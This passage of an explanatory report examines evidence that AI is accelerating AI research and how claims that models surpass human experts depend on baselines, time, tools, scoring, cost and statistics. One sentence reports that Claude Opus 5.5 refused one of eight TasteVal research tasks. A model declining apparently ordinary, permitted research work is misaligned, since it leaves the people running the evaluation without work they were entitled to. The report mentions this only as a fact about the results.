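Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They accepted that strict scoring could hide gradual gains, but pointed out that jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the model did not have to write a long answer. Schaeffer's team replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, and showed that the jumps could disappear when they scored the probabilities a model gave to the options.

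For someone who needs all ten steps of a task done correctly, the jump is real even if the underlying progress was smooth. Schaeffer's team offered a way to predict some jumps by measuring success on each step and calculating the pass rate for the whole task. That requires knowing the steps before any model can complete the task. The simple formula, p¹⁰ where p is the chance of getting each step right, also underestimates the pass rate of agents that notice and repair their own mistakes. Some jumps don't come from scale at all. Bengio and colleagues mention that models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step.

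Averages can also hide jumps. In the discussion that 张 reports, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, describes pass rates on a single task going from 0.5% to 90% during reinforcement learning. Progress looks continuous when it is averaged over dozens of tasks that jump at different times. A government that watches only a general index could therefore miss a sudden change in an ability it is worried about, which is a good reason to test important abilities separately.

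### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The accelerating path depends largely on AI speeding up AI research. The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, although the companies it works with give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating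 AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval does not cover all of the uncertainty. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which is below the interval. METR offers two possible explanations for this lower figure. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before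 on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. A lasting acceleration becomes the better explanation when the unreleased models are included. Evaluators who test only public releases may therefore notice such a change months late.

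METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". Five days after the assessment came out, Anthropic declared that it had met its own policy threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

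Readers cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted case is stronger than the published one. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. Outsiders are relying on METR, which has some reason to be tactful because, as it acknowledges, it could lose future access by criticizing redactions.

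The size of the acceleration surprised some specialists. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), forecasters considered a larger change, in which progress would become three times as fast and six years of advances would take only two. Bengio and colleagues report that the median probability given was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. These percentages are only a rough guide to what people expected, because METR suspected that some participants had understood the question differently from others.

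### Whether the acceleration will compound

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

1. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If both normally grow equally fast and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast for the total rate to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
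2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labor. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, so that with a fixed amount of compute, research output grows with the square root of labor. Two to three times the output then takes four to nine times the labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside.

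Progress would compound if better models speed up researchers further and those researchers then build still better models sooner. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A quantity grows exponentially if its growth rate is proportional to its size. If it starts at 1 and its growth rate equals the square of its size, it follows the curve 1/(1 − t) and becomes infinite at t = 1. No physical quantity does that, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape long before then. But AI has only begun to automate AI research, and nobody knows at what point frictions would flatten the curve.

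The tenfold figure is deduced rather than measured, and it depends heavily on giving labor and compute equal weight. Under the square-root rule, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times the labor. With a labor exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, it would take about five times the labor, and with an exponent of 0.3, nearly forty times. In July 2026, METR published a guess that AI would double Anthropic's overall research output once it made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. That is close to the factor of four that Cotra's rule gives for a doubling, and her higher figures come from the other two steps.

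Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. This fits her estimate, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because such answers are hard to calibrate. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it was making them more productive. Models have improved greatly since then, but it isn't clear that people have become better at estimating the benefit.

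Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. That would require a strong feedback loop in which better models provide more research labor, more labor produces more research, and more research leads to better models. He now thinks better models add much more labor than he had believed. His main doubt is whether labor can keep producing more research when testing ideas requires compute. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without running into that limit. He thinks this rules out some economists' strict position that extra labor makes little difference unless compute speeds up too, but compute could still run short later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers would have to wait for bigger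 training runs to discover them.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson counts this as evidence against the worry about scale, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't judge how close any limit might be. Davidson's reply to the economists also depends on the doubling being real. If the true figure is closer to 1.4, AI has tested the compute limit much less severely. He thinks compounding may or may not happen, and that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without it.

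Judgment could be a bottleneck too. METR recently had models design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, its staff found none of them useful. In the discussion with Patel, O'Neill distinguished research toward a measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target in advance. His example was the decision to pursue intelligence by training models to predict text, when DeepMind was pursuing it through games. AI may be able to optimize the current approach but not invent its replacement. But Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs, so AI could greatly speed up progress without making breakthroughs. All three of Patel's guests thought it credible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years, and Cotra thinks this may already be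 true at Anthropic.

Compounding was also the main disagreement between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil puts it at about 20%. Both consider the difference fairly small and think either probability is high enough to require a serious plan. Despite the lower figure, Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

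## What it means for a model to surpass people at a task

Kokotajlo and Erdil estimated when AI will be better than any human expert, but most announced victories over people are much narrower. A claim that a model is better than people is incomplete unless it specifies which people, what time and tools each side had, how evaluators scored the results, what each side cost, and which tasks they sampled. In several well-known comparisons, changing one of these choices can change the winner.

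### Which people

In 2025, Epoch AI held a contest at MIT to measure how well people do on FrontierMath. About forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of the same problems, more than the average team, which solved 19%. But the eight teams combined did better than the model, solving 35% if a problem counts as solved when at least one team got it right.

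Both human figures have flaws. The average underrates a team with all the relevant knowledge, because no team had an expert in each of the four advanced fields. Pooling the teams gives people up to eight tries at each problem, while o4-mini had one.

Research-level problems also made up 70% of the contest, compared with 40% of the full benchmark, so Epoch AI reweighted the results to correct for the difference.

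| | Average team | o4-mini | At least one of eight teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems | 19% | 22% | 35% |
| Reweighted to the full benchmark's difficulty | about 30% | about 37% | 52% |

The reweighted human figures, 30% and 52%, are unreliable. The same method gives o4-mini 37%, but it scored 19% on the full benchmark, possibly because the contest's easier problems were easier than usual for their difficulty level. Comparing that 19% with the average team's 30% would suggest that o4-mini was worse than the average team, even though it outscored that team on the same problems.

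The choice between the two figures also affects the date of the crossover. By the end of 2025 the best FrontierMath score was 40.7%, between the two human figures, so evaluators could have disagreed about whether models had surpassed people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, whose problems are harder than those in the contest. When models improve this quickly, the choice of baseline may move the date by only months.

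Whether a model surpasses people at judging food also depends on how many people's judgments are pooled. *TasteBench* (2026) tests how well a model predicts which of two products a tasting panel will rate higher. The median panelist, an untrained consumer, agreed with the average of the other panelists on 65.0% of pairs, and the best model agreed on 66.1%. On a wider set of pairs, the model did about as well as two panelists pooled. The model is therefore slightly better than a typical person but probably worse than a panel of ten. The panel is the relevant comparison for a food company that already runs panels.

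*TasteVal*, which tests how well AI chooses research experiments, used a higher baseline: the best human attempt on each task. As few as two of the 24 experts attempted a given task, and adding more could only raise the baseline or leave it unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5's lead might therefore shrink or disappear if ten experts attempted each task.

### Time and tools

METR's 2024 benchmark RE-Bench is the standard example of how much the time allowed affects whether AI or people do better. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. People were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32, though the 32 hours were a total across several separate attempts. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since AI had passed the experts' level on most of these problems by the end of 2025.

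In the FrontierMath contest, o4-mini took between 5 and 20 minutes per problem. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favorite problem. Epoch AI thinks people might have done substantially better with more time. The contest gave them four and a half hours for 23 problems, while a mathematician who needs a result can usually take weeks.

The tools people are allowed to use can affect a comparison as much as the time they are given. In "Building Medical Superintelligence" (October 2026), Microsoft AI describes a study in *Science* that compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. The result is more convincing because the physicians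 had reference materials, and working purely from memory would have put them at an artificial disadvantage.

The physicians were generalists, though, and a hospital would normally send such hard cases to specialists. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%, narrowing the gap from 47 points to 33. The physicians' better results on these more familiar cases account for 11 points of that 14-point change. The study is strong evidence that MAI-DxO outperforms generalists with reference materials on simulated cases, but it does not settle whether the system outperforms specialists or a physician who can examine the patient.

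A model's most important tool is often the software around it. GPT-6 Astra has two scores on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, and much of the difference probably comes from memory. According to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes, the software behind the higher score carries the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. People remember their earlier moves when they play, which is a good reason to use the higher score when comparing the model with them. With that software, Astra took fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

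*TasteVal* comes closest to equal conditions. The model and the experts each proposed experiments to the same coding agent, which ran them on one Nvidia H100 chip. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall, whichever came first. But the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. That is the right rule for comparing a model with an unaided person, but many researchers now work with AI, so a lab deciding whether it still needs its researchers would want to know how they perform with their usual tools.

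### What the evaluators score

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on office work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, such as making a spreadsheet or a slide deck, along with the finished product. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the human's product with a model's, both unlabeled, and chose a winner or declared a tie. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons.

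Counting ties as successes makes it easier to claim that a model has caught up. If two equally good workers tie in a share t of comparisons, each wins (1 − t)/2 of the comparisons and has a win-or-tie rate of (1 + t)/2. If 26% of comparisons are ties, parity is therefore a win-or-tie rate of 63%, not 50%. Claude Opus 4.1's win-or-tie rate was below 50%, so the model was below parity whatever the share of ties.

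OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported a win-or-tie rate of 70.9% and called GPT-5.2 the company's first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". It also stated that the model "outperforms industry professionals". Since the model lost 29.1% of comparisons, it won more often than it lost only if ties made up less than 41.8%, and it won more than half only if ties made up less than 20.9%. In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons with 45 wins, 26 ties and 29 losses, the model would score 71% if ties counted as wins, 61% if they were left out, and 45% if they counted as losses.

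The scores have risen since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 won more comparisons with the professionals than it lost unless nearly 70% were ties, which seems very unlikely. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have lost more than it won if ties exceeded 34.6%. None of these is now its developer's best model, but EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra.

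How to treat a tie depends on what the comparison is meant to show. Epoch AI shows the share of wins by default on its GDPval page and offers wins plus ties as an option. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, gives a tie the full dollar value of the work. That makes sense for a customer who only needs work as good as a professional's, but it would make less sense as evidence that a model is better than professionals.

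The graders also add uncertainty. Two professionals judging the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders could sometimes have guessed which product was the model's. For instance, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Agreement with experts is a poor measure of whether a model has surpassed them. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests research judgment by comparing a model's choices between research proposals with the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Other researchers agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it rightly disagreed with them. *TasteVal* avoids this problem by having the coding agent run the experiments and scoring the results. *TasteBench* doesn't have the problem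 either, because the model's task is to predict the panel's opinion.

*TasteVal* reports two measures that suggest different rates of AI improvement. The main one is how efficiently a model uses experimental compute. It takes the final score of whichever side did worse, the model or the experts, and compares how much chip time each side needed to reach it. If the experts needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier is 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The second measure compares the quality of the final results, regardless of speed. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

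The two trends come from the same runs and are compatible because improvements usually get harder to find as a project goes on. A slightly better researcher may therefore reach a rival's final score much earlier and still finish only a little ahead. For concerns about AI speeding up research, the main measure is efficiency, but final quality matters more to someone who needs the best possible result.

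Average scores can also hide unreliability. The top five models on *Humanity's First Exam* answer 96% to 98% of its easy questions correctly on a single try. On the measure that requires sixteen right answers across four versions of a question, they average 85.8%. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is much higher because errors cluster in certain questions. Visual perception accounts for 73% of wrong answers. Clustered errors are easier to manage than random ones because users can learn which kinds of question to check.

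A recent result in scientific programming doesn't show how reliably a model can beat an expert. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that the model beat an expert's program on 86 of 100 tasks, after spending up to 12 hours improving an existing program. Because it attempted each task only once, it might beat the expert every time on 86 tasks and never on the other 14, or it might have an 86% chance on every task. It would win four times in a row on 86% of tasks in the first case and about 55% in the second. A company planning to run the model unattended would need repeated trials to distinguish between these cases.

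### Cost

An attempt at a *TasteVal* task cost an average of $282 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. These figures cover computing, the AI models' fees and the expert's pay. For the price of one expert attempt, a lab could run Claude about 32 times and keep the best result, which would probably make the model's advantage larger than the published 2.3. That would be a different comparison, though, because the model would get many attempts and each expert only one.

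A higher score sometimes costs less to achieve. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in a run that cost $26,098, and 99.9% with different software in a run that cost $18,817. The first run also used a higher reasoning setting, so the software alone does not explain the difference in cost.

Cost comparisons often leave out the time spent checking the work. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.2 produced GDPval work more than 11 times as fast as professionals, for less than 1% of the cost. Those tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Grading a GDPval comparison took over an hour, so an hour is a realistic estimate for checking each product. If an expert spends that long and has to redo 15% of the products from scratch, each task takes the expert about two hours on average (1 + 0.15 × 7). That is still a large saving, but it makes the expert about three and a half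 times as productive, rather than 11 times.

If mistakes are expensive or hard to spot, checking a model's work could cost more than the model saves. A model may therefore be better than people on average and still not be worth using. Conversely, a customer may reasonably prefer slightly worse work at a hundredth of the price. Cost doesn't change whose work is better, so evaluators should report it next to the score instead of including it in the score.

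### The sample of tasks

GDPval's results depend heavily on which tasks it includes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of only 14% on plain-text tasks, compared with 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on slides. Its win rate would have been 31% on a benchmark split evenly between plain text and slides. GPT-5 did better on plain text, at 22%, even though Claude was the best model overall. File format may not be the cause of these differences, since the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than the others.

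Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations in GDPval by their share of wages in the largest sectors of the US economy, and kept those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. They excluded physical work and tasks that depend on talking to other people, private personal data or a company's own software. Each request contains everything the worker needs to know. In a real job, working out what the client wants can be a large part of the task, and the team found that models did worse when given less context. Even a very high GDPval score is therefore evidence about well-specified office tasks, not whole occupations.

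Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to GDPval's selection method for a different reason. They think AI's effects will be concentrated in a few fields where the most capable models are worth their price, so an evaluator tracking frontier models should test those fields. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading, and leaves out government and real estate. The best model scored 12% when *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the benchmark in early November. That score shows how much harder the tasks are for models than GDPval's, but people would have to try the same tasks to show whether they are ahead.

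Small changes to a task can also affect whether a model surpasses people. Researchers at AI companies rarely have a clean score for how well an experiment went, but *TasteVal* provides one. When the team withheld the score from the model on versions of four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, from slightly ahead of the experts to well behind. The fall is not statistically significant with only four tasks, and the second figure is unfair to the model because the experts had the score when they worked. Still, surpassing experts on a task with a clean score does not show that a model would surpass them without one.

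### Choosing a definition for a purpose

No single definition of surpassing people serves every purpose, so each evaluator can announce a different date for the crossover point. One could object that this makes crossover points useless. Even standards for general AI differ. EconoTimes contrasts OpenAI's standard, based on outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with ARC Prize's, based on learning new skills as efficiently as a person. A model could meet either standard without meeting the other.

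What counts as surpassing people at a task should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI system could take over first consultations should compare it with the doctors who do them now, using the references and tests they normally have. If the system will run without supervision, the hospital should also measure its reliability over repeated attempts. A government that wants to know whether any person or team can still check an AI's work needs to compare the AI with the best experts, working together and with plenty of time. The hospital and the government may reach different dates for when AI surpasses people, but these dates don't conflict because they refer to different events.

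This reply is right, but it gives developers a way to cheat. A company that sees its results first can choose a purpose that suits them, then use it to justify comparing the model with typical adults instead of experts, or counting ties as wins. Evaluators can reduce this risk by stating the purpose and the definition before they run the test. They can also publish wins, ties and losses separately, along with every attempt, so that others can recalculate the result for their own purposes. But some choices, such as the time limit, can't be changed afterwards, because nobody can work out from a two-hour contest how people would have done in a week.

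The five choices do not always matter. Chess programs beat every human player under almost any reasonable conditions. The choices matter most while a model is overtaking people at a task, which is also when developers and governments most need an accurate answer.

A complete statement could take this form: on these tasks, this system, with this time and these tools, did better than these people, with their time and tools, by this much on this score and at this cost. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight *TasteVal* tasks, so the fairest version of that result uses the seven it attempted:

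On seven AI research tasks with a clear score, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.25 times as efficiently as the best of at least two specialists per task (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 4.29). Both sides directed the same coding agent and could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour period. The specialists had no AI help designing experiments or interpreting results. An attempt cost an average of $282 with Claude and $9,123 with a specialist.

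On the same seven tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81. An evaluator who used the central estimate would conclude that it surpassed the specialists too, but one who required the whole interval to be above 1 would not.

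## How human performance is measured for comparison

Few human baselines are good enough to show precisely when a model surpasses people. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 of them against a checklist of recommendations for designing, running and reporting a baseline. They based the recommendations on the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation, and on the ways that psychologists, economists and political scientists compare groups of people. Wei and colleagues concluded that most of the comparisons aren't very trustworthy. Many studies tested too few people, or in effect gave people and models different tasks.

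In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in 101 reports that introduced tests of how well models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 included no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one report mentioned a time limit for people, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that some of these studies may have been careful, but readers cannot tell which.

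### Recruiting and preparing participants

Once evaluators have decided what kind of people to compare a model with, they need to recruit them and check their qualifications. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, recruited biologists with a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience. Recruits also needed at least a year of molecular biology or cloning experience and two years of Python experience. The evaluators checked their résumés.

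An expert in one subject may know little about another, so *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, matched each expert to questions in the right subfield. Otherwise, a chemist's guesses about biology would lower the human baseline. The matched baseline is closer to the performance of a team of specialists than to that of any one scientist, because no participant has to answer every question the model does.

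Participants also need a reason to try hard. *ABC-Bench* paid $200 for each finished task, with a five-hour limit. That is at least $40 an hour, but a flat fee rewards finishing quickly, and a bonus for correct answers would give people more reason to check their work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report such incentives, along with how long people spent on a typical question. A baseline from people who didn't try hard would make a model look more capable, and possibly more dangerous, than it is.

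Evaluators can prepare people by giving them practice tasks or background reading. In *SciPredict*, participants answered the questions, received background knowledge chosen for each question, and answered again. Models went through the same two rounds. For people, though, the second round was also a second try, so they may have improved partly because they had thought about each question for longer.

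Keeping AI out of human baselines has become a separate problem. *ABC-Bench* banned AI help, monitored participants with screenshots from the hiring platform Upwork, and compared their submissions with answers written by AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let its 420 participants look things up with AI tools if they didn't rely on AI exclusively. That may be realistic, but the resulting score reflects an unknown amount of AI help, so an evaluator who used it to estimate when AI surpassed people would be comparing AI partly with AI-assisted work.

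### Giving people the same task

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing people and models under the same conditions. To find out how much conditions matter, Kang and colleagues showed people 960 images, each with a question and two possible answers. They varied how long people saw each image and whether people read the question first. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 people who took part online.

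| | Question only after the image | Question before and after the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| No time limit | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, but only 6 scored higher than people who read the question first and had no time limit. Few evaluators would choose such a short limit, but they could easily overlook the order of question and image, which made a five-point difference even with unlimited time.

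The answer format mattered more. When Kang and colleagues restored the original set of up to five options on four of the benchmarks, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy fell by 18 to 26. An evaluator who gave people two options and models five could therefore reverse the result of a close comparison.

A test can be unfair even when the instructions are identical. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people tested by Kang and colleagues got only 60.6% right even in the best condition, while the benchmark's published human score is 98.95%. The two tests used different sets of questions and answer formats, but much of the gap may be because Kang and colleagues showed images at a fixed size, which may have made some details too small to see. They recommend letting people zoom in or labelling the score as limited by the display. Otherwise a model can appear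 to surpass human vision when it has only outscored people who were shown small images.

### Scoring the results

Graders should not know whose work they are judging. *TasteVal* extended this rule to the coding agent that ran the experiments, which wasn't told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Hiding the source is harder when graders read the finished work, as in Patwardhan and colleagues' GDPval, because a model's style could give it away. Patwardhan's team had each model do every task three times and three people grade each attempt, to reduce the effect of any one grader or lucky attempt.

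Evaluators also need to know how closely graders agree. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts compared research plans that an AI agent wrote with and without an added set of skills. Two experts' ratings of the same plan typically differed by more than the average ratings of the two kinds of plan did. Evaluators could detect a difference that small by averaging many more ratings, but not with only a handful of experts.

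High agreement can also be misleading. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents on senior engineers' work, reports that two engineers agreed on 85% of verdicts about individual criteria, and that AI graders agreed with the first engineer about as often. But where the AI graders were unanimous, both engineers saw the AI verdict before giving their own, which probably raised all these agreement rates.

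### How many tasks and people

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 tasks right and people get 72 of 100 right, with each side working on its own random sample of tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for judging whether the model's 8-point lead could be due to chance.

1. The standard error of a success rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 4.0 points for the model and 4.5 for people.
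2. The standard error of the difference is √(4.0² + 4.5²), or 6.0 points.
3. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the 8-point lead, from about −4 to 20 points.

The interval includes zero, so the test has not shown that the model passed the crossover point. It has not ruled this out either, because a lead of 20 points would also fit the data.

If the model's true lead were 8 points, a test this small would detect it only about a quarter of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, evaluators would need (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.08², or about 440 tasks per side. The 1.96 limits false alarms, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. The 440 human attempts would cost $88,000 at *ABC-Bench*'s rate of $200 a task, or about $4 million at *TasteVal*'s average of $9,123.

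Giving the model and people the same tasks can reduce that number, because only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. In each row of this hypothetical table, the model gets 80 tasks right and people get 72.

| Both right | Only the model right | Only people right | Both wrong | 95% interval for the lead | Tasks needed to detect it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
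| 70 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 1 to 15 points | about 140 |
| 58 | 22 | 14 | 6 | −4 to 20 points | about 430 |
| 52 | 28 | 20 | 0 | −5 to 21 points | about 580 |

In the first row, people and the model mostly fail on the same tasks, and 100 tasks are enough to show that the model is ahead. In the second, their failures are almost unrelated, so testing both on the same tasks barely narrows the interval. In the third, they fail on different tasks, and the interval is wider than it would be with separate samples of tasks.

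Miller recommends using the same tasks to compare two models. The same questions are usually hard for both models, but this may not be true of people and models. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the kinds of question that were hardest for people tended to be the easiest for models. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* reports a similar mismatch for 22 models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. A question's difficulty for models was only weakly related to the difficulty label its writer had given it, although the labels may also be poor guides to what people find hard. Evaluators should still give people and models the same tasks, since otherwise one side might get an easier set, but they shouldn't assume that this will let them use fewer tasks.

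The number of people matters as well as the number of answers. If each person answers m questions, and two answers by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then the answers carry as much information as a set of independent answers smaller by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, if ρ is 0.2 and 50 people answer two questions each, their 100 answers are equivalent to about 83 independent ones, and the interval in the worked example hardly changes. If five people answer 20 each, the 100 answers are equivalent to only about 21, and the interval widens to about −13 to 29 points. That interval is probably still too narrow, because the formula is unreliable with so few people.

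Medical researchers already plan for the uncertainty that comes from which experts happen to take part. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes studies in which several clinicians, called readers, interpret images for a specified task such as diagnosis. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* used 17 radiologists and 500 cases, and cites advice to use at least four readers, preferably more, if the results are meant to apply to other readers and cases. *TasteVal* had only two experts on some tasks. It calculated its intervals by resampling tasks and runs, using a single best human attempt for each task, so the intervals probably leave out much of this uncertainty.

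An interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A model can be clearly ahead of people on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population. Most claims that AI has surpassed people at a kind of work are about the wider population, for which intervals are wider because another set of questions might have given a different result.

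Published confidence intervals are often too narrow, even for models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that typical evaluations give standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If standard errors are understated by that much, an interval labelled 95% would contain the true value only 57% to 76% of the time.

### Testing many models against one baseline

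Recruiting people is expensive, so evaluators tend to reuse one human baseline for every new model. This makes it less likely that there will be any false alarms. Suppose 20 models are all exactly as good as people, and each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing that the model is ahead. With a new group of people for each model, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). With one shared baseline, as large as each model's sample, it is about 21%.

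The shared baseline looks better on that measure, but its false alarms come in groups. If people's true success rate is 80% but they scored only 72 out of 100 through bad luck, about one in five models that are no better than people would seem significantly better. One unlucky human sample could therefore make a series of models all appear to surpass people, and testing more models would not reveal the mistake.

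Checking the results too often causes a similar problem. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) simulated comparisons between equally good systems, in which the evaluator checked the interval after every batch of results and stopped as soon as one system seemed ahead. This gave a false alarm 16.38% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single planned check. An evaluator who keeps adding tasks until a model passes the human score follows much the same procedure.

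Evaluators can demand stronger evidence from each test. Dividing the 2.5% by 20 would keep the total chance of a false alarm below 2.5%, but detecting a real lead would then require more tasks. Other methods stay valid no matter how often evaluators check the results. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies one of these methods to leaderboards and suggests a way to handle models added over time. The simplest precaution is to treat the first result that puts a model ahead of people as provisional and repeat the test with new tasks and new people. Repeating the test delays the announcement, which matters when models improve within months, so a developer might add safeguards after the first result but wait for the second before claiming that its model is better than people.

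### When people take weeks or never succeed

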